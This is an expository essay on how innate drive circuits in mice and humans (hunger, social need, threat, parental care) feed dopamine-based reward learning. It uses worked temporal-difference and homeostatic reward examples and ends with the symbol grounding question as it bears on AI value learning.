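Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, stopped, and only then offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast, even on the first trial. One minute of stimulation was enough to raise intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour gap between the light and the food weakened the effect only modestly. Intake followed a simple curve:

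F(t) = F₀ + (Fₘ − F₀)(1 − e^(−kt))

Here t is the length of the stimulation, F₀ is intake without it, Fₘ is the most intake it could produce, and k sets how quickly intake approaches that maximum, which took about 30 minutes. The curve suggests that AgRP activity gradually builds up some longer-lasting change in downstream cells. The mice would also work for food. After an hour of stimulation, they averaged 223 presses on a lever that delivered food and 28 on a lever that did nothing.

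Thirst works differently. Stimulating certain neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the blood's fluid balance, made mice lick a water spout 508 times, compared with 3 times for controls. But stimulating the neurons for an hour before water was available had no effect on drinking.

AgRP activity also seems to be unpleasant. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided having these neurons switched on, and came to prefer flavours and places paired with switching them off. An unpleasant signal could teach an animal to find food, since anything that led to food would bring relief. AgRP activity falls at the sight of food, which fits this idea because the relief would come soon after whatever the animal did to find it.

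Chen and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that AgRP activity is positively reinforcing because it makes food more rewarding. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, offer a way to reconcile the two conclusions. They measured dopamine, a chemical central to reward learning, in part of the striatum. Activating AgRP neurons did not raise the average dopamine level when there was nothing to eat, but it greatly strengthened the dopamine response when food appeared and weakened the response to cocaine. Hunger could therefore be unpleasant in itself and still make eating much more rewarding.

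The extra dopamine affected how much the mice ate. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, mice with active AgRP neurons ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the dopamine neurons between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. AgRP neurons act on these dopamine neurons indirectly, through another part of the hypothalamus, and roughly halve the number of spontaneous inhibitory signals the dopamine neurons receive.

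Experience also changes how this system responds. Mice had only a modest dopamine response to a chocolate-flavoured pellet when it was new, and a much larger one once they had experience of it. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* adds that cues predicting food quieten AgRP neurons only after the animal has learned what they predict. The circuit makes an energy shortage matter to a mouse from the start, but the mouse has to learn many of the signs that food is near.

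### A dark shape overhead

If a dark disc expands on a screen above a mouse, the mouse will usually run for shelter or freeze. The disc resembles a diving hawk, though a laboratory mouse has never seen one. In 2013 Yilmaz and Meister reported that flight began within a second and that the response depended strongly on the details of the display. In 2016 De Franceschi and colleagues reported that a small disc gliding across the screen, more like a hawk circling in the distance, mostly made mice freeze.

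Evans, Branco and colleagues (2018) recorded from the superior colliculus, the midbrain's visual centre, while mice faced expanding discs. Activity in the colliculus rose with the strength of the threat. Cells in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps organise defensive behaviour, became active around the moment of escape. The connections from the colliculus to the periaqueductal grey are weak and unreliable, so a cell in the periaqueductal grey fires only if many collicular cells are active together. This gives the circuit a threshold, so a faint or brief shadow does not send the mouse running. When the researchers blocked the cells in the periaqueductal grey, mice froze instead of fleeing.

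These experiments show that mice respond innately to a fairly specific sight, but they are weaker evidence of a motive than the hunger experiments. A mouse could in principle run from an expanding disc as automatically as a person blinks at a puff of air. To be part of a reward function, the same detector would also have to make the experience bad, so that the mouse learned to avoid open ground. The colliculus does have routes to the amygdala, which is important in learning about danger, but those connections alone don't show what the mouse learns.

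### Why drive circuits need their own senses

Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the colliculus, so the brain analyses the same scene twice. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden cites this kind of duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees and says he would build two sensory systems into an artificial general intelligence.

He starts from the claim that the visual cortex learns from scratch. Some of its cells may come to respond to hawks, but which ones do depends on what the animal has seen and on chance details of its wiring. The genome therefore can't specify a connection from those cells to an escape circuit. An innate response to hawks needs a detector that genes can build directly, outside the parts of the brain that learn from scratch.

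Other senses have a similar arrangement. Taste signals reach a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, as well as the taste area of the cortex. In fruit flies, smells go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles many innate reactions. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that a separate sensory system can trigger reflexes and also supply the ingredients for reward signals. The mechanism that Morton and Johnson proposed for newborns' interest in faces could do both.

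However, the duplication is only weak evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. A quick midbrain pathway that works early in life would be useful even if the cortex were full of innate knowledge. The inference is stronger in reverse, because if the cortex does learn from scratch, every innate drive has to begin with something that a small fixed circuit can detect, such as a sweet taste or a growing shadow.

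### Company

The presence of companions seems much harder to detect than a shadow. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard investigated how mice detect it. They separated adult sisters that had been living together, housed each alone for up to five days, and measured how long they interacted when reunited. Longer separation produced a stronger rebound in social interaction, up to a limit at about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Isolated mice did not become more interested in objects or more anxious, so the effect was specifically social.

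A miniature microscope showed two separate sets of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, at the front of the hypothalamus. One set was active while a mouse was alone and quickly fell silent when a companion arrived. The other was silent during isolation and active during the reunion. Neither set responded this way to food, a strange female, a pup or being held up by the tail.

Liu and colleagues then controlled the cells with light. Switching on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company made them interact more, and the mice avoided the chamber where these neurons were switched on. Stimulating these neurons before a reunion also increased later interaction, and longer stimulation increased it more. Silencing the isolation neurons reduced the rebound, and so did switching on the reunion neurons. Mice preferred the chamber where their reunion neurons were switched on. The isolation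 neurons are thus somewhat like AgRP neurons, in that their activity is unpleasant and drives the animal towards whatever will stop it. The evidence for the reunion neurons is less complete, because silencing them did not prolong the rebound. The silencing may have missed some of the cells, or mice may have another way of becoming socially satisfied.

The information about company comes largely from touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still showed a full rebound after three days. Blind mice had a normal rebound, and so did mice that could not detect pheromones through the vomeronasal organ in the nose. A drug that dulls touch made the rebound last longer. Thirty trips through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced an isolated mouse's rebound, while thirty trips through a bare tunnel did not. Soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons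 and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

So the circuit responds to cloth partly as it does to company. It contains nothing like the concept of a sister, and in a wild mouse it wouldn't need to, because prolonged soft contact nearly always comes from other mice. The circuit may also respond to cues other than touch, since C57 mice, one of the two strains the team studied most closely, showed no preference for the cloth tunnel but still sought company after isolation.

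The isolation neurons produce different parts of the response through fibres to different regions. Stimulating only the fibres to the lateral habenula, a region involved in negative emotion, made mice avoid the place where it happened but did not change their social behaviour or eating. Stimulating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus made mice eat less but did not cause avoidance or affect social behaviour. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain, contributes to the social part, since blocking its receptors during isolation reduced the later rebound. The reunion neurons connect to the region that supplies dopamine to the striatum, where dopamine rose when the mice met.

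### Pups and mates

Virgin male mice often attack pups, while fathers usually groom them and carry them back to the nest. In 2014 Dulac's laboratory traced much of this difference to neurons in the medial preoptic area that contain the signalling molecule galanin. Killing these neurons badly impaired parental care in both sexes. Activating them in virgin males reduced attacks on pups and made the males groom them.

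The galanin neurons roughly compute whether to treat a pup as something to look after. Smell is an important input. Virgin males without a working vomeronasal organ were much less likely to attack pups and often cared for them instead. The neurons also receive signals from many other regions, and their response depends on the animal's reproductive state.

In 2018 the same laboratory found that these neurons also affect different behaviours through fibres to different regions. Fibres to the periaqueductal grey promoted grooming, fibres to the dopamine system made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach a pup, and fibres to the medial amygdala reduced interest in other adults. The barrier result is the most relevant to the origin of motives, because a mouse that crosses an obstacle to reach a pup is doing more than responding to one right in front of it.

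David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has described a separate hypothalamic circuit for mating. The circuit combines an internal drive state with social contact before mating begins, so the same contact can lead to mating at one time and not at another.

### Stimulating the human hypothalamus

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain to investigate epilepsy or treat other disorders, and these patients, unlike mice, can report what they feel during stimulation. In *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) examined one patient who had electrodes across 170 brain regions. When they stimulated a site near the ventromedial hypothalamus, the patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear. They used fake stimulation as a control, and the effect depended on the amount of current.

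In animals, stimulation around the same region can produce attacks, known as "sham rage", but this patient felt no anger. One possible reason is that a large electrode activates different mixtures of cells and fibres in different brains. The stimulation also had effects well beyond the hypothalamus, since single pulses there evoked responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of cortex. Shame ordinarily involves a thought about how one appears to others, and the experiment does not show that the hypothalamus contains such a thought. The hypothalamus may have supplied a raw unpleasant state that the rest of the brain turned into shame.

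In a case that Hamani and colleagues published in 2008, surgeons stimulated the hypothalamus of another patient, a 50-year-old man, to treat his obesity. *Deep Brain Stimulation as a Tool for Improving Cognitive Functioning in Alzheimer’s* reports that the treatment failed, but the man had sudden feelings of déjà vu and saw himself in a scene from 20 years before. The memory became more vivid as the surgeons raised the voltage from 3 to 5 volts. At 7 volts or more, he flushed, began to sweat and felt unpleasantly warm. The electrodes lay close to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, so the memories are probably weak evidence about innate drives.

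Chen and Macosko list both cases alongside despair and extreme generosity. The despair comes from a 1999 report of a woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply depressed within seconds of stimulation in the midbrain. She recovered within about 90 seconds after her doctors switched it off. Together these reports make it plausible that deep circuits can produce complex human feelings. But each describes a single person with a brain disorder or another serious condition, and the electrodes were far less selective than the methods used in mice.

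### How drives change over a lifetime

The circuits' effects vary with hormones, age and experience. Chen and Macosko mention that puberty, body fat and social dominance each change the strength of competing drives. Parenthood is a well-studied example. Ammari, Kohl and colleagues reported in 2023 that oestradiol and progesterone change the excitability and connections of the galanin neurons during pregnancy. When the researchers removed these hormones' receptors from the neurons, the usual increase in parental behaviour did not develop. Males change too, becoming much less likely to attack young a few weeks after mating, around the time their own pups would be born.

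How much an animal depends on a drive circuit can change with age. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, destroying the AgRP neurons of newborn mice barely affects their feeding, while destroying them in adults leads to starvation. Some of these neurons' connections do not form until a week after birth, so something else must drive newborns to suckle. Social need seems steadier, since Liu and colleagues found no effect of age or the oestrous cycle on the social rebound after isolation. The rebound did vary widely among the six strains they tested, so a drive can be innate and still differ between individuals.

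Early experience can have a lasting effect on hunger. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* describes adult mice that had encountered fat-related sensory cues during development. Even before a lard-rich diet made them fat, their AgRP neurons responded to food and to hunger and satiety hormones as they typically do in obese mice.

The response to threats can change as well. Mice that repeatedly see an expanding disc without coming to harm can learn to ignore it. Mederos, Hofer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the mice needed areas of visual cortex to learn this, but not to keep ignoring the disc afterwards. The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a region below the cortex that can inhibit the defensive response. Here the cortex helped to train an innate circuit, rather than the other way round.

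These changes do not make the drives less innate if the genome also specifies how the drives change. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward function can be written as r = R(s, b), where s is the animal's situation and b is the state of its body, including hormones and age. Food can be worth more to a hungry mouse than to a full one even though R stays the same. Past experience, such as the number of fights won, can also enter through b.

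Calling R fixed would mean very little if b could contain anything an animal had ever learned, so it matters whether a change is more like updating a tally or more like learning. A mouse that learns to ignore the expanding disc may have adjusted just one quantity, the strength of its response. The effect of early exposure to fat cues is harder to classify, because nobody has shown how many separate changes produce it.

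### Other routes to the same behaviour

Switching on a circuit can show that it can produce a state, but the state may also have other sources. For example, newborn mice whose AgRP neurons are destroyed still grow up and eat. Mice also eat normally if they lack the AgRP molecule itself, or both AgRP and another chemical the neurons release. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that adult mice ate less after losing the neurons in some experiments but not others.

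An older objection is that stimulation produces only the outward signs of an emotion. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats while they drank milk or licked their fur. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that the cats showed signs of emotion but mostly kept drinking or licking, and that the signs stopped as soon as the current did. Masserman concluded that these were mechanical responses with no more emotional value than a muscle twitch. He also found that cats still showed emotional behaviour after he removed the hypothalamus.

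The first of these findings does not apply well to the recent experiments. Mice press levers for food long after the light has gone off, and they avoid places where researchers switch on their isolation neurons. A mechanical twitch would not explain this behaviour. The second finding is a bigger problem for anyone who places all innate motives in the hypothalamus. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, whose Steering Subsystem includes the brainstem, where the periaqueductal grey can organise much defensive behaviour.

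The connections also run in both directions. Liu and colleagues traced the inputs to the isolation neurons to 12 areas, including the medial amygdala, part of the hippocampus and the infralimbic cortex, at the front of the brain. Byrnes's account allows for such connections, because a fixed circuit could use what the cortex has learned about the animal's surroundings. The same connections would also exist if the cortex had preferences of its own and used the hypothalamus to act on them. Tracing can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows which cells connect but not what their signals mean. The rats that grew up without a cortex are better evidence on this question, because their interest in food, play and mates can't have come from a cortex.

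## How drive signals become learned values

A hungry mouse has to learn which places, sounds and actions lead to food, and these have to acquire some of food's value. In the leading account, this learning depends mainly on dopamine, which changes the strength of connections in the striatum.

### From hunger to a stronger connection

The AgRP neurons that drive hunger act indirectly on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Bacharach and colleagues stimulated AgRP fibres in each of six regions separately and measured dopamine when food appeared. Stimulating the fibres to the paraventricular hypothalamus had the largest effect. There the AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, a chemical that quietens cells with a matching receptor. When the researchers silenced the cells with that receptor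 directly, food produced more dopamine and the mice ate more, as they do when hungry.

The dopamine seems to matter most around the moment of eating. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons only while mice were approaching food, the mice approached it just as often but ate less.

Dopamine's effect on a connection depends on whether that connection was recently active. In an experiment described in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, Yagishita and colleagues activated single spines on neurons in the nucleus accumbens, made the neurons fire immediately afterwards, and stimulated the dopamine fibres after various delays. Dopamine made the spines grow, a sign of a stronger connection, only if it arrived within a few seconds (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020, *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*).

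This delay is useful because rewards usually come slightly after the actions that produce them. An active connection seems to keep a chemical trace that fades over a few seconds, and dopamine changes the connections that still have one. A simple version of the rule is

Δw = ηeδ

where Δw is the change in the connection's strength, η is the speed of learning, e is the size of the trace and δ is the dopamine signal. The same burst of dopamine can reach millions of connections and still strengthen only the ones that were active just before the reward.

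Much of the research on these connections used brain slices, but Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that reinforcement also affects how connections from cortex to striatum change in intact rats (*Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*). Dopamine neurons also send their signal to the frontal cortex (Schultz, 2015, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*), and researchers have found evidence of similar traces in the cortex and hippocampus. So reward may change an animal's knowledge and plans as well as the values it gives them.

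### The reward prediction error

If dopamine simply rose with every reward, connections that led to food would keep strengthening for as long as the animal kept eating, long after it had learned all there was to learn. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s for artificial systems, avoids this by learning from surprises. Its signal is the *reward prediction error*:

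δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The animal has just left situation s and is now in s′, and r is the reward it received on the way. As before, V is learned value and γ is the discount on later reward. The error δ is positive when the outcome is better than the animal expected and negative when it is worse. The animal then corrects its estimate by adding αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

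Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as zero throughout.

On the first trial the light causes no error, because it has no value yet. The juice causes an error of 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the value of the light to 5. On the second trial the light causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The monkey now partly expects the juice, so the error at the juice falls to 10 − 5 = 5, and the light's value rises to 7.5.

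| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | 9 | 0 | 10 |

If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the light's value drops back to 5.

The monkey has come to value the light, even though no innate drive responds to it. If a sound regularly came before the light, the sound would gain value from the light in the same way. A few innate rewards can therefore give value to a long chain of things that the genome never specified.

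### What dopamine neurons do

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired a short burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. After a light had come before the juice for several days, they fired at the light instead of the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

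Dopamine activity could resemble δ without causing any learning, so researchers tested whether it does cause learning, using an effect called *blocking*. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2013 that rats did learn about the added cue if their dopamine neurons were stimulated. Other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons works like a negative error. Dudhabhate and Costa think the basic resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience (*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026).

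The dopamine response also depends on the state of the body, as expected if r comes from innate drives. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, strong salt water makes a rat's dopamine neurons fire less than usual when the rat has enough sodium. When the rat is short of sodium, the same taste produces a larger burst than sugar does. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) delivered salt water to sodium-depleted rats until some were sated. In those rats, the dopamine response fell sharply just before their behaviour changed, and only after they had received about as much sodium as rats typically lose through depletion.

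### Findings that don't fit

The equation describes some dopamine neurons much better than others, and works best for those that supply the nucleus accumbens. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports that, in monkeys, dopamine varied with the size of the reward at 17 of the 37 sites recorded in the striatum. Even in the accumbens, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple theory predicts no error. Theorists can explain this with a fairly small change to the theory, by assuming that value climbs more and more steeply near a goal.

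A larger departure comes from the tail of the striatum, at the back. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mice moved, and rose less as the sound made the movement more predictable, but it didn't depend on the size of the reward. Stimulating dopamine release there during a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same sound. Their simulations suggest that this signal isn't enough to learn the task, but can make a habit of actions already learned through reward. An animal may therefore come to favour an action partly because it has done it often.

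In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed rats to unrewarded pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine in the accumbens. The responses then declined, faster for B and D, which the rats could predict. When the experimenters reversed the order in another group of rats, the responses to B and D returned immediately. The rats had nothing to gain or lose, so r, V and therefore δ should all have been zero. These results suggest that dopamine also helps animals learn which events follow which, and that a burst of dopamine does not always mean that something was rewarding.

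Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenged the learning rule in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Thirsty mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. With about a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn that the tone predicted the sugar water. With ten minutes between trials, they needed about nine. The total training time was roughly the same, so nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule apparently added nothing. One could make the standard model fit by setting the learning rate α in proportion to the time between rewards, but nothing in the model predicts that relationship.

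Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal looks backwards. As *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains, each reward prompts the animal to compare how often a cue came shortly before rewards with how often the cue was present overall. This dispute remains unresolved. Qian and colleagues argued that the way uncued rewards weaken learning favours forward prediction, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replied that the animals in Qian's study might have treated different cues as equivalent. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* found that prediction errors matched dopamine well if the model let mice infer which of two options was currently better.

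The dispute matters less for explaining where values come from than for predicting which values a given history of rewards will produce. A backward-looking learner also needs something to mark certain events as important, and an innate drive could do that just as well as it could supply r.

### Reward as a reduced deficit

The prediction-error equation takes r as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to calculate it from the state of the body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point, and the animal's overall drive D measures its distance from all of them:

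D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For an animal with only one need, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes D the square of the deficit. Food that cuts the deficit from 6 to 4 gives a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. The same food gives a reward of only 4 − 0 = 4 when it cuts the deficit from 2 to 0. If the animal is already at its set point, the food pushes it 2 units past that point and gives a reward of 0 − 4 = −4, so overeating is punishing.

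With these constants, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal has a water deficit of 6 as well, the reward for the same food falls from 20 to √(6⁴ + 6⁴) − √(4⁴ + 6⁴), or about 11.5. This agrees with experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to the drive D at the start minus D at the end. An animal could then nearly freeze to death on the way without reducing its total reward, as long as it warmed up again afterwards.

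Dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, long before it is digested. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do for the body. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. It also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, even though that water also quenched their thirst. Soft cloth may similarly appeal to a lonely mouse by providing a sensation it associates with company, without the company.

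The theory fits hunger, thirst, salt and temperature, and perhaps also the need for company. It is harder to apply to fleeing a hawk's shadow or caring for a helpless pup, since neither obviously corrects a deficit in the animal's body.

### The salt experiment

If the value of a reward depends on the state of the body, values that an animal learned in one state may be wrong in another. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

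After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Most also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When their sodium returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

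A stored value can't produce this. Suppose the taste of salt was worth −10 during training, so the lever's value was also −10. Once the rat needs salt, the taste is worth +10, but the rat hasn't tasted any, so no new reward has corrected the lever's value. Even after one taste, with a learning rate α of 0.5, the value would rise only to −10 + 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 0, which would leave the rat indifferent. Making the value depend on the body's state as well as the lever doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the rat has had no chance to learn the lever's value while short of salt.

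Simple planning fails too. A rat that imagined the salt and then remembered how good it had been would still arrive at −10. It has to remember that the lever means *salt*, separately from how good the salt was, and then work out what salt is worth to its body now. Several models do this:

- In a version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory that includes a world model, the animal predicts what it is about to consume and calculates how much that would reduce its present drive.
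- Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ depends on the state of the brain and body. If the learned reward is −2 and log κ rises from 0 to 5, the lever becomes worth 3.
- In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor (a thought assessor) forecasts salt in both states, and that an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem responds differently to the same forecast when the body needs sodium.

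The formula with κ is incomplete. If the brain added the same amount to every cue, the rats should also have become keener on the other levers. So κ must apply only to cues for salt, and the brain must be able to tell which cues those are. Robinson and Berridge accept this and say that the rats must have used a memory of the saltiness itself.

Byrnes also raises an alternative he thinks is less likely, that the rats could have learned earlier in life that salty things are good when they are short of salt. Their ordinary food contained some salt, and they may occasionally have been slightly short of it. The experiment can't exclude this, but other evidence shows that rats remember where salt is even when they don't need it. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. Sodium-deprived rats later preferred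 the salt compartment, while normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters swapped the two groups' states, the groups' preferences swapped too.

### Wanting, liking and having a goal

The salt experiment separates five things that people often confuse. *Reward* is the signal produced when the rat tastes salt, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the state of the rat's body. *Learned value* is the estimate left by past rewards, and this estimate was still negative when the lever reappeared. *Wanting*, in Berridge's sense, is the pull of a cue, which here was strong enough to make rats nibble the metal lever. *Liking* is the pleasure of the taste, which researchers judge from the rats' facial expressions and paw movements. An *explicit goal* is an outcome that the animal has in mind and chooses its actions to bring about.

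Wanting and liking changed together in this experiment, so it doesn't show that one can change without the other. Robinson and Berridge think this happens in addiction, where the brain's response to drug cues may grow until people crave a drug that they know will be unpleasant.

Wanting can also occur without a suitable goal. In 1983 Anthony Dickinson and a colleague trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself. For the other group, the lever opened the water door, and the salt door opened by itself. When the experimenters made both groups salt-deficient and disconnected the lever, the two groups pressed it equally often, even though it had produced salt water for only one of them. How much they pressed depended on how much salt water they had encountered in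 the cage. Byrnes suggests that merely being in the cage led the rats to expect salt and made them eager to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to press.

An explicit goal can also be out of date. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty, with neither the lever nor the chain delivering anything. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get it. Byrnes thinks the innate circuits respond mainly to what the animal expects within seconds, while learned value covers outcomes further ahead and needs new experience to correct it. That would explain both results,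 though sugar and salt may also work differently.

### One reward function, many possible wants

Schultz and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, temporal-difference learning arrives at the correct values. If an animal met every situation many times in a world that never changed, its values might depend only on its rewards and how it behaves. Real animals learn from a small and biased sample, so two animals with the same reward function can come to want different things. The same would be true of an artificial learner, even without reward hacking (getting reward in a way the designer didn't intend).

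The order of experiences can have a lasting effect on what an animal values. Suppose one rat first learns that a light predicts food worth 10, and then gets the light and a sound together before the same food. In the simplest models, where the values of cues add up, the light ends with a value of 10 and the sound with 0. A second rat has the same trials in the opposite order. The light and sound first gain a value of 5 each, and then the trials with the light alone raise the light to 10, while the sound stays at 5. Both rats have had the same rewards, but only the second values the sound. A single experience can also change an innate appetite. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* that rats that drank strong salt water for one day had less appetite for salt afterwards.

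An animal also learns only about what it tries. Suppose a rat has two feeding places, one worth 2 and the other worth 10, and starts by valuing both at zero. If it tries the poorer one first and always goes where it expects the most, it will never discover the better one. Ignorance is more useful in one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, where an animal started 30 units from its set point and never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, because it had learned to turn back. This would keep a real animal alive. But its values for more extreme states stayed at zero, neither good nor bad, although those states would have been the worst of all.

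Finally, learned values spread to things that seem similar, and the reward function doesn't determine what will seem similar to a particular animal. Thirsty rats worked for a weaker sugar solution even if they had never drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine think this was because it tasted enough like plain water, which the rats already knew was good for thirst. The stronger solution would have helped them too, but they had never drunk it, or anything that tasted enough like it, while thirsty.

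Dickinson's experience on holiday in Sicily shows how value can attach to the wrong thing. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close enough to see the fruit, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. Presumably he had the usual innate reaction to being sick, but his brain had connected it to the watermelon, which hadn't caused the sickness.

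## How fixed circuits can respond to learned concepts

Dickinson's nausea at the sight of watermelon was an innate reaction to something he had learned. People also react strongly to things much harder to sense than a fruit. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed, and the unpleasantness would come largely from innate circuits. But no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist or a colleague, and the genome could not specify in advance which neurons would come to represent this particular scientist.

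The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term *symbol grounding problem* for the general difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Byrnes uses it for the narrower question of how a fixed innate circuit can respond to a concept that the cortex has learned. His first long treatment of that question, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), offered only examples of the kind of algorithm that might be involved. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) attempts an answer.

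In that account, learned knowledge is a vast collection of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". A pattern's location in the cortex gives a small clue to its meaning, since one in an auditory area probably has to do with sound. But hearing that Xiu thinks you are cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of data in the same areas.

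### What the genome can reach

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this problem prevents the genome from hard-coding most human values. He compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably have a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write a program before training that will find it, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. For the same reason, Turner argued, the genome can't specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, so it can't directly make that thought frightening. He said the same of thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner or meeting someone of higher status.

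Turner accepted that the genome could build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the retina arrive in a predictable place. His argument therefore doesn't apply to hunger, pain or a mouse's fear of an expanding disc. It also doesn't strictly require the cortex to learn from scratch, because a cortex with some innate content could still store the concepts it learns later in unpredictable places.

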